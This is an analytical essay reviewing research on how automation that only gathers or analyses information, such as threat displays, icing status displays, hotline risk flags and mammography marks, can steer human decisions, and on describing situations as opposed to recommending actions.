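# How AI that only gathers and analyses information can steer human decisions

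## The four stages of automation and where the decision is said to lie

Automation means giving a machine work that a person used to do. Much of it takes no action. A radar screen shows a controller where the aircraft are, and a bank's scoring program estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, but a person decides what to do next. "Information-stage automation" is a convenient name for systems like these, which gather information, analyse it, or do both, but neither recommend an action nor carry one out.

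The arrangement is popular because it seems to leave decisions to humans. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, accepts that AI can support analysis but wants human operators to remain "the sole decision-making authority", according to *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article on the AI framework of the European Union's aviation safety agency. Whether AI can support analysis without reducing that authority depends on what analysis involves, and engineers have a standard way of dividing it into parts.

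### Four stages, and levels within each

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. They roughly follow the order in which a person handles a task (notice, interpret, choose, act), and people in the field usually call them stages.

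The care of a hospital patient whose condition is getting worse can involve all four stages. At the acquisition stage, a monitor tracks pulse, temperature and blood pressure and sounds an alert when a reading leaves the normal range. At the analysis stage, software combines the abnormal readings to reach a diagnosis, such as a bloodstream infection. At the decision selection stage, a program recommends a particular antibiotic and dose. At the action implementation stage, an automated infusion pump delivers the drug.

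Each stage has a level of automation, which is the machine's share of the work and can range from fully manual to fully automatic. At a low level, analysis software might plot temperature and white-cell count on one chart and leave the doctor to interpret them. At a high level, it might print a single diagnosis. Similarly, a treatment program might list five options, or it might order one drug unless the doctor objects in time. Parasuraman and his co-authors stressed that the level can differ from stage to stage. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and still have a physician choose every treatment.

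Stages and levels together determine the degree of automation. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA (Wickens, 2021), describes this as the amount of mental and physical work that the machine replaces. The degree rises when the machine moves on to a later stage or when the level goes up within a stage.

Designers still use this vocabulary. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* assigns levels separately to acquisition, analysis, decision making and implementation, and *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of automation as part of a shared language for people who build AI systems. In a response to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want room for other ideas such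 as teamwork and trust. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. The criticism does little to undermine the four stages as names for the parts of a system, but it casts doubt on predictions about users, including the prediction that the human will still be the one deciding.

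### Why designers stop before the third stage

Up to the diagnosis, the hospital's machines report only what is wrong. The treatment advice is the first output that recommends an action, and designers usually assume that authority passes to the machine at this point. A diagnosis is true or false, but several treatments may be compatible with it. Choosing one requires weighing side effects, risks and the patient's wishes, and a person who has done this can answer for the result. When a machine recommends a treatment, it has already done that weighing for the person.

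There is also a psychological reason, which has more research behind it. Parasuraman and colleagues made the effect on human performance their primary test for choosing stages and levels. Their secondary tests included the machine's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. People who no longer choose and act tend to lose track of what is happening. Wickens attributes this partly to complacency, the failure to monitor a system that has been reliable so far, and partly to the generation effect, in which people remember poorly what they have not done themselves. Their manual skills also decay.

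The lumberjack in Wickens's title refers to the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In the same way, a higher degree of automation brings better results while the machine works and worse ones when it fails, especially the first time. Wickens cites a meta-analysis of studies that varied the degree of automation, which supports both sides of this trade-off. It also found that people's awareness of the situation declined weakly as automation increased, but Wickens warns that this correlation does not show causation.

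Designers who stop automation at analysis hope to keep much of its help while limiting the drop in performance when it fails. An experiment with a simulated NASA robot arm, which Wickens describes, gives this hope some support. Operators had to move the arm past hazards to a target, judging its position from three camera views. They worked by hand, by hand with an orange on-screen guidance line that showed how far they were off target, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with faultless automation and then completed six trials in which it worked correctly. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the path ran into a table, and the hazard warning also failed.

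On the good trials, speed and accuracy improved from manual control to the guidance line, and again from the guidance line to the autopilot. On the bad trial, operators did worst with the autopilot, as measured by collisions with the table and entries into forbidden zones, and only slightly worse with the guidance line than with manual control. Wickens concludes that automating the assessment of a situation is worth doing, and that seems right given these results.

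But the experiment measured whether people notice in time that a machine has gone badly wrong. It is much weaker evidence of who was in charge on the six trials that went well. The operators with the orange line moved the arm by hand, and they had smaller tracking errors than operators without it, meaning they kept closer to the path the automation had marked. Nobody would object to this when the path is good, but it means the human can be in control while the machine largely determines where the arm goes.

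In experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, which Wickens also reports, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that advised manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After a run of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that led into the path of another aircraft, and the participants' success rate dropped. The experiments leave a related gap because they tested faulty advice but did not include a failure of a tool that only assesses the traffic. Wickens says the full experiment remains to be done.

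### Two displays of the same sky

Wickens's own illustration of stages and levels is a cockpit aid for avoiding collisions. For simplicity it folds the four stages into two.

| | Situation assessment (early stage) | Decision aid (late stage) |
|---|---|---|
| **High level** | Display only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat | Make the decision, and sometimes execute it: "climb" |
| **Low level** | Display all nearby aircraft | Offer possible courses of action: "climb or turn left" |

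Both displays in the assessment column are information-stage automation, because neither tells the pilot to do anything. But they differ greatly in what they leave to the pilot. To show only the greatest threat among nine nearby aircraft, a display needs a rule for choosing it. The rule might pick the aircraft that is nearest now, the one whose course will bring it closest, or the one that is hardest to predict, and these could be three different aircraft. Whoever wrote the rule chose between these criteria months before the flight.

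The pilot sees only one symbol, off to the left, so the obvious response is to turn right. If the second most dangerous aircraft is on the right, the screen doesn't show it. The pilot can still climb, descend or hold course, but no longer has the information that would have given a reason to do so.

The example also shows a limit of ranking systems by a single degree of automation. Such a scale can rank two systems when one has the later stage or the higher level and the rest is equal. It cannot rank the single-threat display against the menu "climb or turn left", because the menu belongs to a later stage but a lower level. A pilot who has the menu and a full picture of the traffic can check one against the other, while a pilot who has only the single symbol can check it against the view from the window and the radio. The menu arguably leaves the pilot more of the decision than the single-threat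 display does, even though only the menu recommends anything.

### Steering, informing and manipulating

The single-threat display may steer the pilot's choice. Steering is a change in what people choose that is caused by how information is selected or presented, while the underlying facts stay the same. It can be unintentional. One could test for it by showing similar pilots the same nine aircraft on two accurate displays. If more pilots turn right with one display than with the other, the difference is steering.

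Informing people also changes their choices, and is supposed to. A pilot who learns of an aircraft hidden in cloud and turns away from it has responded to a fact, and any clear and accurate display of that fact would have had the same effect. Steering is the part of the effect that depends on which accurate display the pilot got. A real display nearly always both informs and steers, so only a comparison between displays can separate the two effects. Steering is not always harmful. A pilot with a few seconds to spare may well do better with one symbol than with nine.

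Susser and colleagues observe that to manipulate something can broadly mean to steer or control it, as surgeons do with fine instruments, but they are concerned with a narrower sense. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Their earlier article, *Online Manipulation* (2018), puts hidden influence at the core of the concept. The traffic display need not hide its influence or exploit anyone's weaknesses. Its manufacturer can print the threat rule in the manual and still steer every pilot who flies with it.

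*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, separates three claims in their argument: that online technology influences its users, that this influence is manipulative, and that such manipulation deprives people of their autonomy. According to the reply, the loss of autonomy does not follow from the manipulation alone and needs empirical testing. Steering belongs with the first claim, so one can measure how far a display moves people's choices without first settling whether it wrongs them.

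### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have two terms for the pilot's position. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows much less does better to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal, as long as their aims do not conflict too much. The subordinate then has real authority but no formal authority.

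In their model, if the superior learns the relevant facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate holds real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If an overloaded superior learns the facts one time in five and the subordinate learns them nine times in ten, the subordinate holds real authority in 72% of cases. Urgency has a similar effect to overload because it leaves less time to investigate, and people often buy information systems because they are overloaded or in a hurry.

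The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has private interests and proposes a project, whereas an information-stage system proposes nothing and may have no interests. But when the superior can verify the facts, the subordinate gets its way by choosing which ones to pass on, and a system that filters information also passes on only some facts.

Real authority shifts further when people show automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and checking evidence themselves. This leads to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no signal, as when a pilot with a blank display misses an aircraft plainly visible through the windscreen. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong signal despite other evidence, as when the pilot swerves to avoid a false symbol although the controller has just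 reported the area clear. Both errors can occur without the machine recommending anything, but only if its output is wrong or missing when it matters. Steering can occur even when every symbol on the screen is correct.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how strong these effects are, including formal models of persuasion and experiments that compare displays describing a situation with displays commanding a response. In each case, the quantity to estimate is how much of the outcome a system can determine by changing only what it shows and how, when the facts are fixed, the system recommends nothing, and the human makes the final choice.

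## Describing a situation compared with recommending an action

Researchers can test how much it matters that a machine only provides information by giving one group of people a description of a situation and another group a recommendation based on the same analysis, then comparing what the groups do. Such experiments go back at least to 1990, and many use simulated aircraft, weapons or patients. They concentrate on trials in which the machine is wrong, because when it is right, it is hard to tell people who rely on it from people who would have found the right answer alone.

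### When the machine is wrong

Aircraft icing suits this comparison well because the right response depends on where the ice is. The pilot has to lower the nose if an iced wing stalls, but pull it up if the tail stalls, because a tail stall makes the nose drop by itself. It can be hard to tell from the cockpit where the ice is. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on looking for ice, although they cannot always see the tail, especially at night.

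As part of the same project, Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group flew unaided. Another had a status display, which describes the situation (here, where the ice was). The third had a command display, which shows what to do (for example, lower the nose). Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight ice on the tail, and four no ice. The displays were correct 70% of the time.

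Correct information helped with either display. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. When the information was wrong, both aided groups did worse than the pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was larger with the command display and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

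That is a reasonable conclusion, but the 89% combines both displays. If it averages two groups of equal size, as the design suggests, then pilots with a wrong status display stalled at least 78% of the time, because the command group's rate cannot exceed 100%. This is more than two and a half times the unaided rate. A wrong description could do so much harm because the location of the ice largely determines how to respond to a stall. Pilots who believed the ice was on the tail had only one sensible response, so the status display determined that response almost as firmly as a command would have.

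Judging by the same figures, pilots would probably have been better off without either display. If the rates hold for all the approaches, the average stall rate at 70% reliability is 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%, against 30% for unaided pilots. The displays would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate. This is roughly in line with Wickens's estimate that automation beats unaided work when its reliability is above about 75%.

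Other experiments also found, with some qualifications, that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong descriptions. In a 1990 experiment, which Parasuraman and colleagues cite in their article on the four stages, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft using status information, a recommendation, or both. The aid's errors did more harm when people had received a recommendation than when they had received only status information and had to draw their own conclusion.

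In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people use aids to choose targets in a simulated command-and-control task. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended a choice. When an aid was usually right, its occasional errors did more harm if it made recommendations. When an aid was often wrong, its errors did harm whether it recommended a choice or only organised information. The participants apparently could not discount a poor source of information well enough to protect themselves. The advantage of describing over recommending therefore depends on how good the description is, and it was clearest with fairly reliable aids.

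Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) ran the 36-participant robot-arm experiment in which a faulty guidance line led into a table. They concluded that a medium stage of automation seems preferable. The experiment is weaker evidence on this question than it first appears, because its highest condition was an autopilot. It therefore compared describing a situation with carrying out the action, and recommending an action fell somewhere in between.

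The guidance line may also have done more than describe the situation. The automation had chosen the path, and the only obvious use for the line was to follow it, so in practice it was close to a recommendation. Yet it added little harm on the trial where it was wrong. This suggests that having their hands on the controls and their eyes on the arm protected the operators. Wickens reports that people look less at a process as its degree of automation rises.

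The comparison with manual control also needs care, because the operators who worked by hand on the failure trial received the wrong coordinates too, as numbers instead of a line. Wickens finds that the guidance line did little harm compared with manual work, but this is weak evidence of how the guided operators would have compared with people who had the correct coordinates.

### Combining the experiments

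*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect. Three of these researchers had published the meta-analysis with Huiyang Li in 2014. It covers 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" in the title).

Few of the original articles gave effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They also ranked the conditions by how well people performed, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation between the two rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

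While the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation broke down and people had to take over, performance fell as the degree of automation rose, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. In the six experiments where the automation crossed from analysing information to selecting actions, the correlations were +0.68 when it worked and −0.90 when it failed. On this evidence, people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine starts choosing actions for them.

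The −0.90 is based on very little data, so it is weaker support for stopping at information than it looks. The analysis was also post hoc, meaning that the analysts had not planned it in advance. They tested several other possible explanations for the results, such as training and the number of simultaneous tasks, and the boundary was the one that stood out.

Only two of the six experiments appear to have supplied any data on failures. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reproduces part of the meta-analysis in a table, and the failure column is blank for two of the six, including Sarter and Schroeder's. Crocoll and Coury's experiment and the one by Rovira's team also seem to have contributed no failure data, because the correlations from the other two experiments, −0.82 and −1, already average −0.91. The same three researchers ran those other two experiments.

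Tau also doesn't show which conditions differ. It is (C − D) / √(P × Q), where C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and P and Q are the numbers of untied pairs in each ranking. If an experiment compares manual work, a description and a recommendation, and both aids improve performance equally, two pairs are in the same order and the two aids are tied on performance. Tau is then 2 / √(3 × 2), or +0.82, although recommending was no better than describing. Some of the +0.68 may therefore reflect the difference between having an aid and having none.

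More importantly, "failure" in this part of the meta-analysis means a complete breakdown, after which people must do the machine's job by hand, not what happened to Sarter and Schroeder's pilots. Such a test shows whether people have kept their skills and their grasp of the situation, but not what they come to believe while a working aid gives them wrong information. The analysts counted following wrong advice without noticing as a sign of lost situation awareness, and situation awareness declined only weakly with the degree of automation (−0.29 across 11 experiments). The −0.90 is a reason to keep people in practice at choosing actions, but it has little bearing on how far information steers their choices.

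Whether the pattern applies to professionals is also disputed, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning went back to four older studies in nuclear plant simulators. In one of them, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with faults. The researchers searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track of what the process was doing, and found 17 probable cases. Plant experts then examined these cases and did not find the decline in performance that the researchers had expected.

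In another of the four studies, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves list some weaknesses of this study: most of the participants were engineers, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the system.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a stronger test, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The model's predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

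Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in the simulated plant, where a valve would not close, while the computer system supporting the crews kept working. More support may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They add that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The awareness measure covered which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' ratings of their own experience of being out of the loop followed the lumberjack pattern.

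The point about the valve seems right, because a study in which the aid never fails cannot show that the aid's failures are harmless.

The laboratory results still need to be confirmed with experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. The nuclear studies do not settle how describing compares with recommending, because they varied the automation of procedures, which are already instructions. The icing experiment tests that comparison more directly in professionals.

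### The same judgement as a flag and as a recommendation

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, changed only the form in which people received a machine's judgement. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether he was white or African-American and whether the text identified him as Muslim. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

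One group decided without help. The other four groups saw the output of a language model based on GPT-2. For two of these groups, the researchers had trained the model to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short example sentences. The other two groups saw the output of an unbiased model. Within each pair, one group saw a recommendation to call the police or send medical help, and the other saw a flag for risk of violence only where the model's output was to call the police.

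Participants who decided without help showed no significant racial or religious bias. The table gives the results for the other groups as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a call to the police doubled, and a ratio of 1 means they did not change.

| | Recommendation | Flag | Approximate p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased model: effect of the man being African-American** | | | |
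| Clinicians | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.25 |
| Non-experts | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.07 |
| **Biased model: effect of the man being Muslim** | | | |
| Clinicians | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.03 |
| Non-experts | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) | 0.003 |
| **Biased model: effect of its advice to call the police** | | | |
| Clinicians | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | below 0.001 |
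| Non-experts | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) | below 0.001 |
| **Unbiased model: effect of its advice to call the police** | | | |
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.07 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.001 |

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased decision-making. They base this on finding significant bias with recommendations but not with flags. But a significant result and a non-significant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other, and the confidence intervals for bias overlap in three of the four comparisons. Overlap does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the odds ratios directly.

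The last column does this with their published figures. It divides the difference between the logarithms of the two odds ratios by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where each standard error (SE) is the width of the confidence interval on the logarithmic scale divided by 3.92. Flags clearly reduced bias against Muslim men. The evidence is weaker for African-American men, and the difference among clinicians could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for clinicians who saw flags extends to 1.65, so it includes a bias as large as the one that recommendations produced.

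The evidence that people followed recommendations more than flags is much stronger. With the biased model, a recommendation to call the police nearly quadrupled the odds that non-experts would do so, while a flag had no detectable effect. The flag carried much the same information, since the instructions had linked calling the police to the risk of violence, so much of the influence must have come from the recommendation's form. The forms also differed in one other way. When the model favoured medical help, participants in the flag groups saw nothing, while the others saw explicit advice.

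In the icing experiment, a wrong description influenced pilots nearly as much as a command, but in the hotline experiment a description had little effect. One likely reason is that the hotline participants had the call summary and could judge the risk of violence for themselves, while the pilots had much less to check their display against. If so, a description leaves people free to make their own decisions when they can see for themselves what it describes.

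Clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags, with an odds ratio of 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased model's flags because it called for the police unreasonably often. If so, clinicians can tell good flags from bad ones, which would be encouraging. But the difference between the two odds ratios, 1.57 and 0.87, is only borderline significant (p is about 0.05 by the same method), so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

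The weak influence that protected non-experts from bad information may also have kept them from using good information, since they showed no detectable response even to the unbiased flags. The experiment cannot show whether the protection was worth the loss, because it measured how often people called the police and not whether they were right to.

### When recommendations lead to better decisions

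The case for describing is strongest when errors are common or very harmful. Even Bragg and colleagues think command displays may be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, though the command may sometimes be wrong. A status display may be more effective when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

Suppose a correct recommendation improves the outcome by *g* more than a correct description does, and a wrong recommendation worsens it by *l* more than a wrong description does. If the aid is right with probability *r*, recommending is better on average when *r* × *g* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *l*, or equivalently when *r* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). If the extra harm is four times the extra gain, recommending is better only when the aid is right more than 80% of the time. The case for recommending gets stronger as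 machines become more reliable, unless the harm from their remaining errors grows too.

Recommendations appear more helpful in recent medical experiments than in the older work. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for experts making time-critical decisions about life-saving interventions. Compared with no AI support, a synthesis of the patient's information did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy, but a synthesis together with recommendations improved it. This does not prove that the recommendations made the difference, for the same statistical reason as in the hotline experiment, and the study tested only one type of synthesis. Participants also sometimes made the wrong decision despite receiving a correct recommendation.

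The study's explanation is that recommendations that conflicted with people's first judgement made them reconsider. People made their early decisions with limited information, and a synthesis may not have challenged those decisions in the same way. A doctor who suspects one injury can read a summary of the patient's condition as support for that suspicion, but cannot read a recommendation to treat a different injury that way.

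*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared the decisions of clinicians who received a recommended treatment, options to consider or options to avoid when treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The type of advice significantly affected the quality of their decisions (p = 0.002). Decisions were best with the recommended treatment, although the improvement over unaided clinicians was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077).

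Yet the recommended treatments were often poor. Clinicians who always followed them would have made the optimal decision only 31.8% of the time. The figure would have been 31.2% for clinicians who always followed the options to consider, and 43.2% for those who always followed the options to avoid, which is about what clinicians achieved unaided. The clinicians who received a recommended treatment must often have rejected it, and they seem to have overcome bad advice better than those who received a list of options.

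All three types of advice concerned what to do, so this experiment compares stronger with weaker recommendations and has no purely descriptive condition. It also scores decisions against a single standard of what is optimal, so it could not measure any benefit of giving doctors a description and leaving them to weigh risks and wishes themselves.

Still, the sepsis result counts against the idea that people accept recommendations blindly. A recommended treatment is clearly an opinion, and an experienced clinician can compare it with their own choice. A selective or mistaken description may be harder to resist, because it does not prompt the clinician to agree or disagree.

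## Highlighting, alerts and what the system leaves unmarked

People in the hotline experiment could read every word of a short call summary, so a flag added little to what they could judge for themselves. But many users of information-stage automation have more to examine than they can look at closely. A scout may have a whole hillside to search, and a radiologist in a breast screening programme has four X-ray images to read for each of many women. Designers help them with cues, which are marks, highlights or alerts that direct attention to one item among many. A cue affects where people look, and therefore what they know when they decide, even though it does not recommend an action.

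### How a cue changes a search

*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) gives formulas for a simple psychological model in which a person searching without help inspects items one at a time and stops on finding the target. With *N* items, *t* seconds to inspect each one and *a* seconds to respond, the search takes *a* + *tN*/2 seconds on average, because people find the target about halfway through. If there is no target, it takes *a* + *tN*, because the person inspects every item before giving up. A cue that is always right cuts the time to *a* + *t*.

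With 48 items at a quarter of a second each, such a cue reduces the inspection time from six seconds to a quarter of a second. Real searches are less orderly, since bright objects stand out and people have hunches about where to look, but Warden considers the model a reasonable approximation. The time saved all comes from items that the person no longer inspects. Someone who looks at 24 objects before finding the target may notice something else that matters, which a person who looks at only one would probably miss.

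Cues also change how people interpret the items without them. Suppose software marks the X-rays of 90% of women with cancer and 70% of healthy women. A mark then raises the odds of cancer by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.9/0.7), while the lack of a mark cuts them to a third (0.1/0.3), so the lack of a mark is stronger evidence. People can reasonably find an unmarked image reassuring, but the danger is that they will be more reassured than they should be.

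A person can therefore miss an unmarked target in two ways. They may never look at it, because the cue ended their search early or drew it elsewhere. They then have nothing to judge, like the pilot whose display leaves out the second most dangerous aircraft. Or they may see it, feel unsure, and dismiss it because the system did not mark it, giving the absence of a mark more weight than what they saw. The two cases usually look the same in the records, which show only that the person did not respond.

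People can also look at something without noticing it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it. Concentrating on nodules was enough to make them miss it, even with no software guiding them.

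### Accurate cues and unexpected targets

Military research offers some of the best evidence that a cue can steer people without being wrong. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), eight civilians and eight Army personnel acted as scouts. They sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. On each trial they looked for a tank, a soldier or a land mine. An arrow on the display pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier.

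On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared near the tank or soldier. It never had an arrow, but the researchers made it stand out from the background more than the other targets did and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

The arrows made people much faster at finding mines but not significantly more accurate, because people found nearly all the expected targets anyway. The nuclear device was the most important object in the landscape. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank with an arrow, even though the arrow led them to within 15 degrees of it. They could report only one target per trial, so getting to the tank quickly left less opportunity to come across the device.

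The arrows pointed at real tanks, and the scouts overlooked the device because the display drew their attention to those tanks. The pilots in the icing experiment, by contrast, stalled because their display was wrong. The scouts' misses show steering in the strict sense, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Tanks always had arrows and soldiers never did, so tanks being easier to spot may explain part of the gap.

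Newer experiments with augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a view of the world, have had mixed results. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room containing 48 objects using headset cues that were occasionally wrong. Warden cites this study among the evidence that people follow wrong cues, and do so more when the cue looks more realistic. Warden's own three experiments used a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. Cues made searches more efficient, and people again followed the wrong ones, but they showed only a trend towards missing a less expected, high-priority target that had no cue.

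Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, tested the same thing in a video game in which players watched for threats. In the first experiment, a rare, uncued threat appeared repeatedly, and cues for the common threats did not clearly reduce players' chances of spotting it. In the second, the rare threat appeared only once, and players given cues for the common threats missed it more often than players without cues. A third experiment, in virtual reality, had a similar result for informative cues.

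One explanation is that people who have met the rare threat before keep some attention free for it. But Yeh and colleagues' scouts also met the nuclear device repeatedly, and the arrows still seem to have hurt their detection of it, so familiarity cannot be the full explanation.

### When an alert does not sound

An alert signals that something needs attention now. Much of its appeal is that people can stop watching for the event themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured what happens when such an aid gives no alert. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events. The researchers told them that the aid could fail, but that the gauges and map were always right.

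Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 100 events. The aid did not flag six of them, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). For another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 65% of the time although the instruments contradicted it.

The aid gave students instructions as well as information, so their responses to its wrong instructions are weak evidence about systems that only inform. Their responses to events the aid missed are better evidence, because in those cases it recommended nothing. Even so, students who had become used to instructions may have taken the lack of one to mean that no action was needed.

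Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer of the 12 that it got wrong. If these rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would have improved overall performance until it mishandled about one event in five. That is close to the break-even point in the icing experiment, although this calculation treats every event as equally important.

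On average, the students believed the aid notified them of events 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain their reliance on it. Errors were more common among those who felt the aid let them offload responsibility. The more often students thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made, which suggests that doubt offers some protection. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites similar evidence from Kunar and Watson, who found that people relied less on cancer-marking software when they heard it was more fallible.

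People may act on an alert even when they know it isn't sufficient evidence. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The alert described a situation and left the response to the pilot, so it is closer to pure information than the students' aid was.

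### Marks on mammograms

Breast screening provides the most detailed evidence, because it has used cues for decades and follow-up can establish which women had cancer. A reader, usually a radiologist, examines X-ray images called mammograms and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that may be abnormal. It was meant to stop readers from overlooking these areas, not to tell them whether the areas were cancerous.

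Older software marked far too much. One widely used product, the R2 ImageChecker, placed about two marks per case. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. According to the review, American rules required radiologists to read the images before seeing the marks and forbade them to disregard a finding because the software had left it unmarked.

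In a British trial of the ImageChecker, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the software's marks, and their average performance did not differ significantly. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) investigated what happened when the software missed a cancer, which had occurred too rarely in the trial to study well. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in eleven, and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial examined the cases with the marks.

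These readers recalled 52% of the cancers, far fewer than the researchers expected. The researchers then gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers to find out whether the cases were hard. Those readers recalled 68% of the cancers. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
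| Cancers left blank | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, left blank | 94% | 88% |

Experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and Alberdi and colleagues judged that six were probably invisible on the images. Of the remaining blank cancers, readers with marks recalled 33% and readers without marks recalled 54%. The difference remained highly significant.

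The table does not clearly show that blank images mislead readers, though it is often taken as proof that they do. Readers with marks recalled fewer women of every kind, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. With the six invisible cancers excluded, the odds of recalling a woman whose cancer was left unmarked were 2.4 times as high among readers without marks. For correctly marked cancers, the odds were 2.1 times as high, a difference that blank images cannot explain. This second difference was not statistically significant, but it raises the possibility that the group with marks was just more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the results from the first.

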